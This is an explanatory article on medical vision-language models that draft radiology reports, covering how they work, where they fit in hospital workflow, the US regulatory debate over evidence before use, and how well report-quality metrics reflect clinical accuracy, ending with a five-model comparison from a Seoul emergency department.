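# Clinical validation of medical vision-language models: speed, hospital workflow and regulatory approval

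## What medical vision-language models do and how they would be used in a hospital

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a chest X-ray and a line about the patient's symptoms, it can describe the heart, the lungs and anything that looks abnormal. Others answer questions about an image or caption tissue slides. Most start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

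Much of the commercial effort has gone into radiology, because a radiologist, a specialist doctor, normally has to write a report on every scan, and the number of scans is growing faster than the number of radiologists. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two companies, Cognita and Aidoc, whose software drafts chest X-ray reports for a clinician to edit, approve or discard. Aidoc's tool would cover more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026).

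### From image to words

A VLM of this kind has three parts. An image encoder, which is a neural network, converts the picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network, the projector, converts those numbers into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates the text. *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026) calls this the "encoder-connector-decoder" structure and distinguishes it from an older design that only scores how well an image and a piece of text match. The older design can pick the most likely sentence from a list, but it cannot compose a report.

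According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025), the version of Google's open model MedGemma that accepts images joins an encoder of 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a language model of about 4 billion. The software first resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder then turns it into 256 image tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). A token is the unit that a language model works on, usually a word or part of one, and here there is one for every 56-by-56 block of pixels. Hospital radiographs are often more than 2,000 pixels on a side, so much of their fine detail is lost before the language model receives anything. How much this matters depends on the task. Google's team found that many medical vision tasks worked reasonably well at half the 896-pixel resolution.

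The projector mostly changes the format of image tokens so that the language model can process them like words in its prompt. In *CXR-LLaVA*, a VLM for chest X-rays, the encoder outputs each image token as 1,024 numbers, and the projector converts it to the 4,096 numbers the language model uses for each word. Scans with many slices also need to be compressed. A single brain MRI study can yield 20,000 image tokens or more, so the model in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* compresses each imaging sequence to 64 tokens before passing it to the language model. A study with five sequences would become 320 tokens.

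Then the text begins. The language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one (often simply the likeliest), adds it to the input and repeats the calculation. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, write the probability of a whole report *r* as a product of these steps:

$$P(r \mid v, u) = \prod_{t=1}^{|r|} P(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t})$$

Here *v* stands for the image tokens, *u* for the text prompt, and *r* with the subscript "<t" for everything generated so far. The last term matters most for safety, because each new word depends on the draft's earlier words as well as on the image. The findings part of a report can run past 200 tokens, which takes more than 200 calculations in a row. *ECHO* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model that generates tokens in parallel to cut the delay.

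Srivastava and colleagues tracked how heavily an existing VLM, LLaVA-Rad, weighted the image tokens at each step as it drafted reports on 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public archive from a Boston hospital. As the drafts grew longer, the weight on the image fell steadily and the weight on the preceding text rose. They suspect that this shift produces a particular kind of hallucination (a statement that the image or record does not support), in which the model adds a finding because it often accompanies one already in the draft. For example, heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs (edema), so many training reports mention both. Once a draft mentions an enlarged heart, "edema" becomes a likely next word, even if the lungs look dry. The explanation is plausible, but the measurement covers one model and 100 images, and attention weights are only a rough guide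 to what drives an output.

Their remedy runs the model twice for each token, once on the full image and once with the relevant region masked, and favours words whose probability depends on the region being visible. The score for a candidate word is

$$(1+\alpha)\log P_{\text{full}} - \alpha \log P_{\text{masked}}$$

with α set to 1. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that "edema" has a probability of 0.5 with or without the heart and lungs in view, while "normal" has 0.4 with them and 0.2 without. Ordinary generation picks "edema". The corrected score works out as 0.5 squared over 0.5 for "edema", which is 0.5, and 0.4 squared over 0.2 for "normal", which is 0.8, so "normal" wins. The method beat the comparison models on the standard measures of report quality. In those tests, though, the masks came from radiologists' eye movements and hand-drawn outlines on the same archive of images, and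 a new patient's X-ray arrives with neither.

Training explains some of the other weaknesses. Developers usually show the model pairs of images and reports and adjust it to predict the next word of the real report. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* that this teaches a hospital's writing style as much as medicine, because the model is rewarded for reproducing stock phrases and then does worse at hospitals that use different ones. The Microsoft team added a second training stage, reinforcement learning, which scores complete reports and adjusts the model towards higher scores. When they left a count of clinical errors out of the score, errors stopped falling during training.

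### Drafting and detection

Hospitals have used a simpler kind of image software, computer-aided detection (CAD), for years. CAD marks or flags findings that its developers chose in advance, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on an X-ray, but does not write a report.

The two differ in their output, though the technology inside may be much the same. DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool, which the FDA, the US medical device regulator, cleared in September 2026, runs on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). It is still CAD because it detects suspected abnormalities and shows their location.

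A draft report might include the line "Small left pleural effusion, larger than on the previous examination." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) This line states whether there is fluid, how much, on which side, and how it has changed, and it can be right about three of these and wrong about the fourth. A draft that covers the whole chest and doesn't mention a fracture may also lead the reader to assume there is none, whereas a radiologist who uses a pneumothorax detector knows that the tool did not check the ribs.

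This makes drafts much harder to test. A developer can check a detector by counting the real cases it catches (its sensitivity) and the normal images it correctly leaves unflagged (its specificity). Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every finding a draft might contain would be "infeasible". Sham Sokka of DeepHealth said that validation of detection tools has centred on sensitivity, but a drafting tool also needs high specificity. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, finds them generally weak at measuring and precisely locating abnormalities, though the models vary a lot.

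Detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check whether each flag is correct, Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). A draft report replaces some of that checking with proofreading the text against the image.

### One chest radiograph, from scanner to signature

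When a patient arrives in an emergency department short of breath, the doctor orders a chest radiograph (chest X-ray) and types in the reason, which radiologists call the indication. A radiographer takes the image, and the machine sends it to PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores the hospital's medical images and displays them to clinicians. The examination then joins the worklist, a queue of unread studies ordered by urgency and waiting time. Triage software can move a suspicious image towards the front. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which such software cut the average wait for a chest X-ray report from 11.2 days to 2.7.

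A radiologist then opens the study, usually with the patient's earlier images alongside, and dictates a report. Speech-recognition software such as Microsoft's PowerScribe turns the dictation into text inside a template. The report normally has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the likely meaning. The radiologist proofreads the report and signs it, which makes it the hospital's official reading. Emergency doctors often look at the image themselves and start treatment before the report is signed.

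The model would draft the report after the image reaches PACS and before the radiologist would normally dictate. As the image arrives, the hospital's systems would send the model a copy, along with any other data it can use. Harrison.ai's drafting software takes the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports, according to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). By the time the radiologist opens the study, the draft should be in the reporting software in place of the usual empty template. The radiologist compares it with the image, corrects it and signs. Blankemeier describes the new job as "QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements".

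Liu and colleagues found that their model did better when it had the patient's previous X-ray and report, which radiologists also use. But several well-known models, including GPT-5 and MedGemma, barely beat a crude baseline that copied the previous report. Copying can look like skill when a patient's condition has not changed. The models did worse on patients whose condition had improved or deteriorated, and these are the patients for whom the new X-ray matters most.

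Delivering a model's text to the software the radiologist is using is a separate task. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) opens with a radiologist reading a chest CT while one AI tool puts its findings in PACS, another posts a risk score to its own worklist and a third needs a separate login. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a connector, now sold by HOPPR, that takes findings from whichever VLM a practice has chosen and places them in each radiologist's own PowerScribe templates. Presto does not interpret the X-ray itself.

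Radiologists may not be the only doctors who read the drafts. In June 2026 Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group and Aidoc customer, was planning to try Aidoc's drafting tool in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Its chief clinical innovation officer, Barry Stein, talked to Palmer about putting it "in the hands of clinicians" already comfortable with X-rays. If that means emergency doctors would act on a draft before a radiologist has signed it, the safety question changes, because some decisions would be made before the expert check.

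### Kinds of study

Researchers can test a drafting model in conditions more or less like real care, and much of the dispute over these products is about how realistic the tests need to be.

Retrospective evaluation, the furthest from clinical use, runs the model on past cases. Liu and colleagues did this with archived X-rays, and also asked four radiologists to rate the resulting reports from 1 to 5 and mark the errors. Such a test can show how often the output disagrees with a reference report or an expert, but not what a doctor would do with the draft or how the model would perform on future patients. Expert ratings are also an inconsistent standard, as agreement among the raters was only 0.54, where 1 would be perfect.

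In a reader study, clinicians read the same set of cases with and without the model. This can show whether the model's drafts change accuracy and reading time under test conditions, but not how the same clinicians behave late in a shift, with interruptions and a patient waiting. Harrison.ai's release cites a pilot of this type in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%.

Shadow deployment runs the model on live cases but hides its output from the people giving care. It can show, at little risk, how the model performs on the hospital's actual patients, including those with bad images or missing histories, and whether the software connections work reliably. But because nobody reads the drafts in time to act on them, it cannot show whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes.

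A prospective study is planned in advance and follows new patients as they are treated. For a drafting tool, it is more informative if clinicians use the drafts, because it can then show what they accept, what they edit and which errors they miss. Without a fair comparison group, it cannot show that the model caused any improvement, because the department may also have hired staff or changed its shifts around the same time.

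A randomised trial avoids that problem by randomly choosing which patients, radiologists or shifts get the drafts. It can show whether the tool itself changed speed, errors or patients' health. It cannot easily measure rare harms unless it is very large, and by the time its results are out, the company may be selling a newer model. The study types here are ordered by how close they are to patient care, not by quality, so a careful reader study can be more informative than a sloppy prospective one.

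### Uses beyond the radiology report

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, could use the same technology to describe slides. MedGemma's training data included about 32.5 million small image patches cut from such slides, compared with about 231,000 examples from the chest X-ray dataset MIMIC-CXR. However, its pathology skills were tested with multiple-choice questions on 450 patches, a much narrower task than writing a report on a whole specimen. For eye care, the training data included about 199,000 photographs of the retina, and the model's task was to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Models could also comment on live video from surgery or endoscopy (a camera passed into the body). This would be more demanding because the images arrive continuously and a comment on a polyp helps only while the doctor can still reach it.

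### The position in late 2026

Radiology practices in the United States already use drafting models on real patients' scans, within research studies approved by ethics boards. Companies may not sell these models there for routine use until the FDA authorises them. As of June 2026, it had authorised none of the tools that Palmer described, and in late November Harrison.ai still labelled its own as investigational. The FDA was still asking the public how it should evaluate generative AI devices, with comments due by October 19, 2026.

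## Three views on how much evidence should come before use

The FDA put its question to the public because the people who build, use and study these models disagree about the answer. Some want evidence from real patients before hospitals use draft reports routinely. Others would let hospitals start now, with a doctor checking every draft and the manufacturer tracking the model's performance after sale (postmarket monitoring). A smaller group would examine and license models much as states do with doctors. Nearly everyone wants some monitoring, and they disagree mostly about what should come before use.

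### Proof on patients first

Dutta, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models in diagnostic imaging*, reviewed research published between January 2017 and May 2025 and concluded that technical progress had outpaced clinical validation. They reported that about 22% of AI-written reports contained factual errors, and they found little testing on data from several outside hospitals. In one study, human experts accepted 77.7% of the reports, but accuracy fell on complex cases. The 22% figure is a rough guide at best, because the models are now at least eighteen months old and a factual error can be anything from a misplaced scar to a missed tumour. The review's conclusion is also fairly mild. They think VLMs are not ready for autonomous use and are mainly valuable for assisting radiologists, which is what the companies say they are selling.

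The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) wrote to the FDA that errors in imaging software worry its members because they may be silent. Staff notice when a scanner breaks, but a model that overlooks a small pneumothorax still produces a fluent report, and the hospital may learn of the miss only when the patient comes back. RSNA added that performance depends on the patients, scanners and workflow, so good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. Developers have trained most imaging models on archived cases alone, and prospective trials remain scarce.

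The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) calls for evidence of benefit to patients for any tool that steers diagnosis, because accuracy on archived images did not predict whether computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms would help them. Clinics adopted CAD widely before anyone had good evidence that it did. A large comparison of mammograms read with and without CAD later found no gain in sensitivity, specificity or cancers detected, and some groups of radiologists were less sensitive when they used it. An earlier analysis had found more recalls and false positives with CAD.

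This history also supports the case for monitoring, because studies of the software in routine use exposed the problem. But academic researchers did those studies and published them in 2007 and 2015, after clinics across the country had bought the software.

Eun Kyoung Hong worries more about the radiologist than the model. She asked Palmer whether radiologists would dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre drafts, given the risk of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking). If she is right, testing the model alone will miss the main harm, which is to radiologists' expertise and may develop over months. Only a study of radiologists using the drafts could find it. Hong doesn't want to keep the technology out, and she regards draft reporting as inevitable.

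### Supervised use now, with monitoring

The case for starting now rests on the harm caused by delays, such as the 11.2-day average wait without triage software in the trial described earlier. Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries, writes in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) that a radiologist may not read X-rays taken at night in rural American hospitals until much later. It adds that radiologists in Sydney or London can have AI tools that detect hundreds of findings across chest X-rays and other scans in under 90 seconds, while colleagues in Chicago work without them. Cognita's Louis Blankemeier told Palmer that the FDA itself sees a need to "add capacity to the radiology workforce".

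Harrison.ai puts the projected US shortage at up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. That is hard to believe, because the American College of Radiology (2026), the country's main professional body, represents only a little over 40,000 physicians, including radiation oncologists and nuclear medicine specialists. The figure probably comes from a forecast that combined radiologists with other specialists. A much smaller shortage would still leave patients waiting, so the argument still holds, but 42,000 is too unreliable a figure for deciding how much risk to accept.

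Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) makes a second argument, that a study before sale is a snapshot of one model version and one test population, frozen months before launch. It argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Rare findings support part of this argument. If a finding appears in one X-ray in a thousand, a study of 1,000 X-rays has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, while a model running in several hundred hospitals would be shown it every day. The article proposes running the device every night on artificial test cases that resemble each hospital's patients and comparing its answers with the expected ones. This would catch a model that had changed, but it would be less good at catching mistakes on the sort of patient the artificial cases leave out.

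Everyone making this argument would profit from lighter testing before sale. Harrison.ai and Aidoc sell the software. Cognita belongs to Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice that already uses Cognita's drafts in research studies. Innolitics prepares FDA submissions for clients and builds the testing systems it recommends, and its consultant says that premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the cost estimates come from people with a reason to stress one side.

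The workload argument assumes that drafts save time, which even the sellers do not take for granted. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told Palmer that the accuracy needed to help radiologists is "very, very high", because a draft that a radiologist doesn't trust brings no benefit. Alon Bergman, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who favours licensing, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that tools which help existing clinicians do more are still limited by the supply of clinicians, and that pushing more patients through may worsen burnout.

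A harder problem with monitoring is that somebody has to know the right answer. The cheap way to monitor a drafting tool is to compare each draft with the report the radiologist signed and count the edits. But if the radiologist overlooks the model's mistake and signs, the two match and the draft is counted as a success. The model will therefore look better as radiologists come to trust its drafts more. A reliable check needs a second reader who has not seen the draft, or a later scan or biopsy, and those cost money. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has warned that no US health system can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use (Stanford Medicine, 2025).

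Supervision may not be much more reliable. Chevon Rariy, a physician on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven for *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (2026) that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every output is unrealistic in the long term.

### Licensing the model like a clinician

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, like developers, start from the premise that nobody can test in advance every exchange a general-purpose model might have. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, they argued that medicine has already solved this problem for doctors, who can't be tested on every patient they will see. Doctors pass exams, work under supervision and renew their certification, and patients accept that as good enough. Patel and Blumenthal would have a model take certification exams, work under expert clinicians as a resident does,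 and go through retraining and recertification over time. Craven reports that they leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board should be in charge.

Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra had worked out a similar scheme in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. A summary by Penn LDI includes their step-by-step comparison, which runs roughly like this:

| Step | Clinician | AI model |
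|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Accredited degree, national exams, supervised training | Tests of defined skills, then a supervised pilot at accredited health systems |
| Scope | Which services, for which patients, with how much independence | Which functions (reading images, for example), for which patients, with how much independence |
| Hospital approval | Hospital grants privileges, reviews results, can suspend | Hospital's AI committee sets local limits, tracks quality, can switch the model off |
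| Keeping the licence | Continuing education, periodic reassessment | Yearly rerun of updated tests, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | State board can fine, suspend or revoke | Board can require fixes, impose probation, suspend or revoke, and keeps a public record |

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published the most specific version in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The model would have to at least match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing a set number of cases. After that, it would get a licence for a defined scope, renewable every year or two. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the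 system, and developers' fees would pay for it.

Their proposal covers AI that acts without a clinician reviewing each case, so it doesn't directly apply to a draft that a radiologist signs. The Bressman scheme does, because it lists image interpretation among the functions a board might approve. Under that scheme, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while a model holds a restricted licence or does high-risk work, and liability would pass to the developer only as the model became more independent. A radiologist who signs a bad draft would probably be liable.

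For the next several years, Oscar Freyer and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology are closer to the advocates of monitoring, though they are sometimes grouped with the licensing camp. They see training and qualifying AI agents like clinicians as a long-term possibility. In the meantime, their *Nature Medicine* paper favours voluntary alternative pathways, according to TU Dresden's summary, *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025). A company could choose to have regulators judge its product on its performance in use and update the terms as results come in. If the company misbehaved, regulators could move the product back to the ordinary route.

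Exams work for doctors partly because training also gives doctors skills that the exams don't test, which weakens the otherwise attractive licensing analogy. A person who can answer hard questions about heart failure after years on the wards can almost certainly tell a left lung from a right one. A model's abilities are less even. General models of GPT-5's generation do very well on written medical questions, but in Liu and colleagues' test, the reports GPT-5 drafted were little better than copies of the previous report. An exam for a drafting model would have to test drafting on images the developer has never seen, so it would start to resemble the validation studies that the licensing camp considers inadequate.

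Unlike a doctor, a model can change its behaviour everywhere overnight after a software update, so a yearly rerun of the tests might come months late. A model's blind spot also endangers patients at every hospital that uses it, rather than in a single department as a radiologist's would.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the Bressman paper, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the paper's proposal a "clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility. They thought somebody would still have to check a model's specific potential for harm before use, which probably means keeping a central regulator. They doubted whether medical boards could acquire the expertise for the job and called liability a "thorny question" that the proposal had not resolved.

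Licensing also has commercial backers. Patel works for a company that builds medical models. According to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, companies that make AI agents for healthcare are lobbying federal officials for a single national licence to avoid different rules in every state. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reported that in August 2026 the FDA also floated a "competency-based approach" that drew partly on how clinicians earn their credentials.

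### The petition over detection software

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to act on the monitoring argument. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the consultancy Rubrum Advising filed the petition on the company's behalf, and the FDA opened it for comment under docket number FDA-2025-P-5560. The petition covered triage software and CAD, including versions that score how suspicious a finding looks, but not report drafting.

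Most such devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Harrison.ai asked the FDA to waive this step for companies that already held a clearance. A company with one cleared tool for detection, diagnosis or both could launch any other tool in that group. A cleared triage tool would allow only more triage tools. In return, the company would monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the results, put the instructions inside the software, and sell only to sites that train their users and limit use to people able to read the images unaided. Audits, complaint handling and recalls would continue. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* (2025), estimated that the affected categories made up about 15% of the clearances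 on the FDA's list of AI devices.

Much of the saving would have come from reader studies. The rules for detection and diagnosis software require evidence that it improves readers' performance. They do not specify a large reader study, though the FDA commonly recommends one. The American College of Radiology explained to its members that an exempt company could choose another method, and the FDA would not have reviewed that choice before sale.

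The ACR sent its formal reply on February 24, 2026, neither endorsing the petition nor flatly opposing it. It reported that its members feared a rush of new devices that the FDA would lack the resources to police, and that they thought one clearance was weak evidence of a company's skill with other scans or body parts. They also objected that hospitals would have to take on the work of checking the software without being paid for it. Large institutions might manage this, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. In the ACR's view, the FDA's existing database of device problems would not help much, because radiologists who disagree with the software rarely file a complaint and instead just write their own reading into the report.

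If the FDA did grant the petition, the ACR wanted ten changes. Among them were:

- a public summary of each exempt device, to replace the one that companies publish after a 510(k) clearance
- compulsory participation in an independent national registry that compares results across hospitals
- random and targeted FDA audits of companies' monitoring
- closer matching between the old device and the new one, so that a chest X-ray clearance would not cover a chest CT tool.

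The ACR also said that clearance of a narrow tool built on an older kind of neural network should not exempt a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, the technology behind VLMs, unless the new product does a similarly narrow job.

The College therefore only partly belongs to the proof-first camp, since it did not ask for prospective trials. It even suggested that, if only qualified readers used the devices, the FDA could stop requiring proof of improved reader performance and rely on the software's accuracy alone. Manufacturers would welcome that change, and it would leave Hong's question about diluted expertise untested. The College also has a stake in the outcome, because it runs Assess-AI, one of the registries that companies could join to meet its proposed condition.

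RSNA opposed the petition outright, as did most of the more than 45 commenters, and the FDA denied it on April 1, 2026. Carey quotes the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency argued that a past clearance may not show that a manufacturer can develop devices well, let alone that it will develop the next one well. Over several years, FDA reviewers had put on hold every submission they eventually cleared in one category of CAD, each time at least partly because of weak performance testing or poor results. Many of the companies behind those submissions already had a CAD device on the market. The agency also objected that companies would judge their own products' risks and write their own monitoring plans, with no mechanism for the FDA to evaluate them.

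Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same record, arguing that if every submission is put on hold, the FDA should reconsider its requirements. The figure alone can't settle this, because it would be the same whether companies tested badly or the standard was unreasonable. It would help to know what the companies changed before clearance. The FDA is right if they mostly fixed real faults, but if they mostly dropped findings to get through, as Harrison.ai suspects, patients may have lost something useful. The company says the FDA does not systematically track such cuts.

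The FDA's other reason applies more directly to draft reports. One of its criteria for such exemptions is that users could readily detect a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone, or that the change would not materially raise the risk. The petition claimed that radiologists would notice such changes by looking at the images. The FDA answered that the truth about a patient is often unknown when the radiologist reads the scan. For example, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right about a suspicious spot on a mammogram. Some findings in a draft report, such as the position of a breathing tube, are easier to check, but a radiologist may be unable to tell from the scan alone whether a faint shadow is pneumonia.

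The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, in which the agency approves a set of updates in advance. Harrison.ai says these plans do not solve its main problem, the cost and design of the studies. It now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of large reader studies, give weight to data from hospitals abroad, and count faster reading as a clinical benefit. The same dispute will arise over Harrison.ai's drafting software, which received breakthrough designation in November 2026.

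### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for a shorter wait. Much of it turns on factual questions that studies could answer:

- How often do drafts contain clinically significant errors, meaning mistakes that could change a patient's care, when the model reads a hospital's ordinary patients? RSNA expects performance to drop outside the developer's test data. A large drop would also undermine licensing exams.
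- Does the draft arrive before the radiologist opens the scan, even at the busiest hour?
- After checking and correcting the draft, has the radiologist spent less time than dictation would have taken, and does the patient get a result sooner? The workload argument fails without this, however accurate the model is.
- What share of the model's false statements and omissions do radiologists catch, and does it fall after months of mostly good drafts? Supervised use depends on this more than on anything else.
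- Which failures can a study of affordable size reveal before sale, and which appear only across hundreds of thousands of patients? For the second kind, would anyone notice in time?

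## Whether test scores predict performance on real patients

Developers usually estimate how often drafts are wrong by testing the model on archived cases. According to Medical Device Network (2025), the FDA regards retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks (standard sets of cases with known answers) as a baseline, not as a forecast of how a device will perform in use. Test scores might still predict that performance fairly well, depending on what they measure and how the model achieved them.

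### How a draft gets its score

The usual way to score a model's draft report is to compare it with the report a radiologist wrote for the same image. Older measures such as BLEU, which came from machine translation, count shared words and phrases. But "evidence of pneumothorax" and "no evidence of pneumothorax" share nearly all their words and mean opposite things, so newer measures compare the findings.

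Many of these use F1, which combines two numbers. Precision (*P*) is the share of the draft's findings that also appear in the radiologist's report. Recall (*R*) is the share of the radiologist's findings that the draft includes. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a draft lists 100 findings, including all five that the patient has, its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.05. The ordinary average of the two is more than 0.5, while F1 is less than 0.1.

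CheXbert-F1 uses software to mark which of 14 labels, such as pleural effusion, each report mentions, then measures how closely the marks match. RadGraph F1 is more detailed, breaking each report into entities (body parts and observations) and the relations between them, such as "located at" or "suggestive of", as *RadVLM* (2025) explains. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) calls RadGraph F1 the current standard for judging clinical content.

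Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." The draft is identical, except that it has "right" instead of "left". Counted by hand under RadGraph's scheme, the radiologist's report has eight entities: small, left, pleural, effusion, pneumothorax (marked absent), heart, size and normal. The draft matches seven, so precision, recall and F1 are all 7/8, or 0.875. It matches four of the five relations, missing the one in which "left" modifies "pleural", which gives 0.8. The average of the two is about 0.84, a very good score, even though the error could lead a doctor to drain the wrong side of the chest. The draft gets a perfect CheXbert-F1 of 1, because CheXbert's labels do not record sides.

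A draft report that gives the correct side but says "tiny" instead of "small" loses one entity and one relation, so it scores 0.84, the same as a draft that gives the wrong side, although the change in wording would not harm a patient. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) calculates a separate RadGraph F1 restricted to left and right, which would catch the wrong side.

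Automated scores for radiology reports vary in how well they match radiologists' judgement. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) used 50 chest X-rays with four candidate reports each, in which six radiologists had counted the errors. For each pair of reports on the same X-ray, they checked whether the score favoured the one with fewer errors, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. BLEU favoured the better report in 45% of pairs, CheXbert-F1 in 59% and RadGraph F1 in 65%. On missed findings alone, RadGraph F1 was no better than chance. Two newer measures that use a language model to compare the reports, GREEN and CRIMSON, reached 74% and 77%. The candidates were real reports on other patients, so they may not contain the mistakes that models typically make.

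Even a perfect comparison with the radiologist's report would not penalize a draft for missing a rib fracture that the radiologist also missed. Schwartz and colleagues tried to address this with a measure that uses a second VLM to estimate which of 69 findings are in the image. It agreed with the radiologists 73% of the time, but it ignores a finding's side and severity, and its accuracy is limited by the second model's. They also scored a report that contained no findings. Depending on the measure, this report scored higher than the drafts of Microsoft's MAIRA-2 model on 1% to 91% of studies.

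The scores also change little when a report contains a few errors. *CTest-Metric* (2026) inserted errors into CT reports, and the lowest level of errors reduced RadGraph F1 by only 0.09. BERTScore, which compares the general meaning of two texts, fell by just 0.02 at a much higher level. A small lead on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model is safer.

### Why checking one finding at a time does not scale

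A developer could skip the text comparison and test each finding separately, as for computer-aided detection. Suppose a drafting model can report 100 findings, each with 99% specificity, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that a normal study gets through without a false finding is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The rest have at least one:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

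A model with 99% specificity on each of 100 findings would look excellent on any one of them, but if its errors were independent, it would report at least one false finding in 63% of healthy people. To bring that down to 5%, each finding would need a specificity of about 99.95%. Confirming that for one finding with 95% confidence would take roughly 6,000 patients who don't have it, with no false positives.

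The 63% is only an illustration, because real mistakes are not independent. A blurred or badly positioned image can cause several at once, so fewer healthy patients would be affected and some would get several false findings. But the figure does show why radiologists can find a model exhausting even when its results on each finding are good.

### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

Another approach is to have radiologists judge whole reports and to check the findings against CT, which shows more than an X-ray. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did both at Seoul National University Hospital. The study included 478 adults who came to the emergency department with fever or breathing symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025 and had a chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. Five VLMs wrote a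 report on each X-ray without seeing the patient's history or earlier images. Three chest radiologists then rated those reports and the hospital's original one, in random order and without knowing the source of each.

The raters used RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for reviewing colleagues' work. Its worst grade, 3b, means a miss that is both unacceptable and clinically significant. They also judged whether each report was usable, clear and free of hallucinations. The percentages below are shares of about 1,430 ratings.

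| Source of report | Grade 3b misses | Usable with minor edits at most | Hallucinations | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma (Google) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
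| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead, the only one of the five models that is not open source, did better than the radiologists' routine reports, whether residents or board-certified radiologists wrote them. The other four had more serious misses than the radiologists. Well-written reports were not reliably accurate. Lingshu's were among the clearest, but it missed all nine cases of pneumothorax.

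In the hallucination column, Lim and colleagues counted only statements that could not have come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan the model never received. They counted an invented pneumothorax as a false positive instead. When their figures for 15 types of finding are added up, AIRead's reports contained 265 findings that CT did not show, compared with 73 in the radiologists' reports. An enlarged heart accounted for 89 of AIRead's 265. Of the 889 findings that CT did show, AIRead's reports contained 494 and the radiologists' reports contained 307.

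That tradeoff may suit an emergency department, where a missed pneumonia is dangerous and a CT scanner is nearby. It would be worse for a clinic that screens mostly healthy people. The raters may also have scored it favorably, since RADPEER is mainly about misses.

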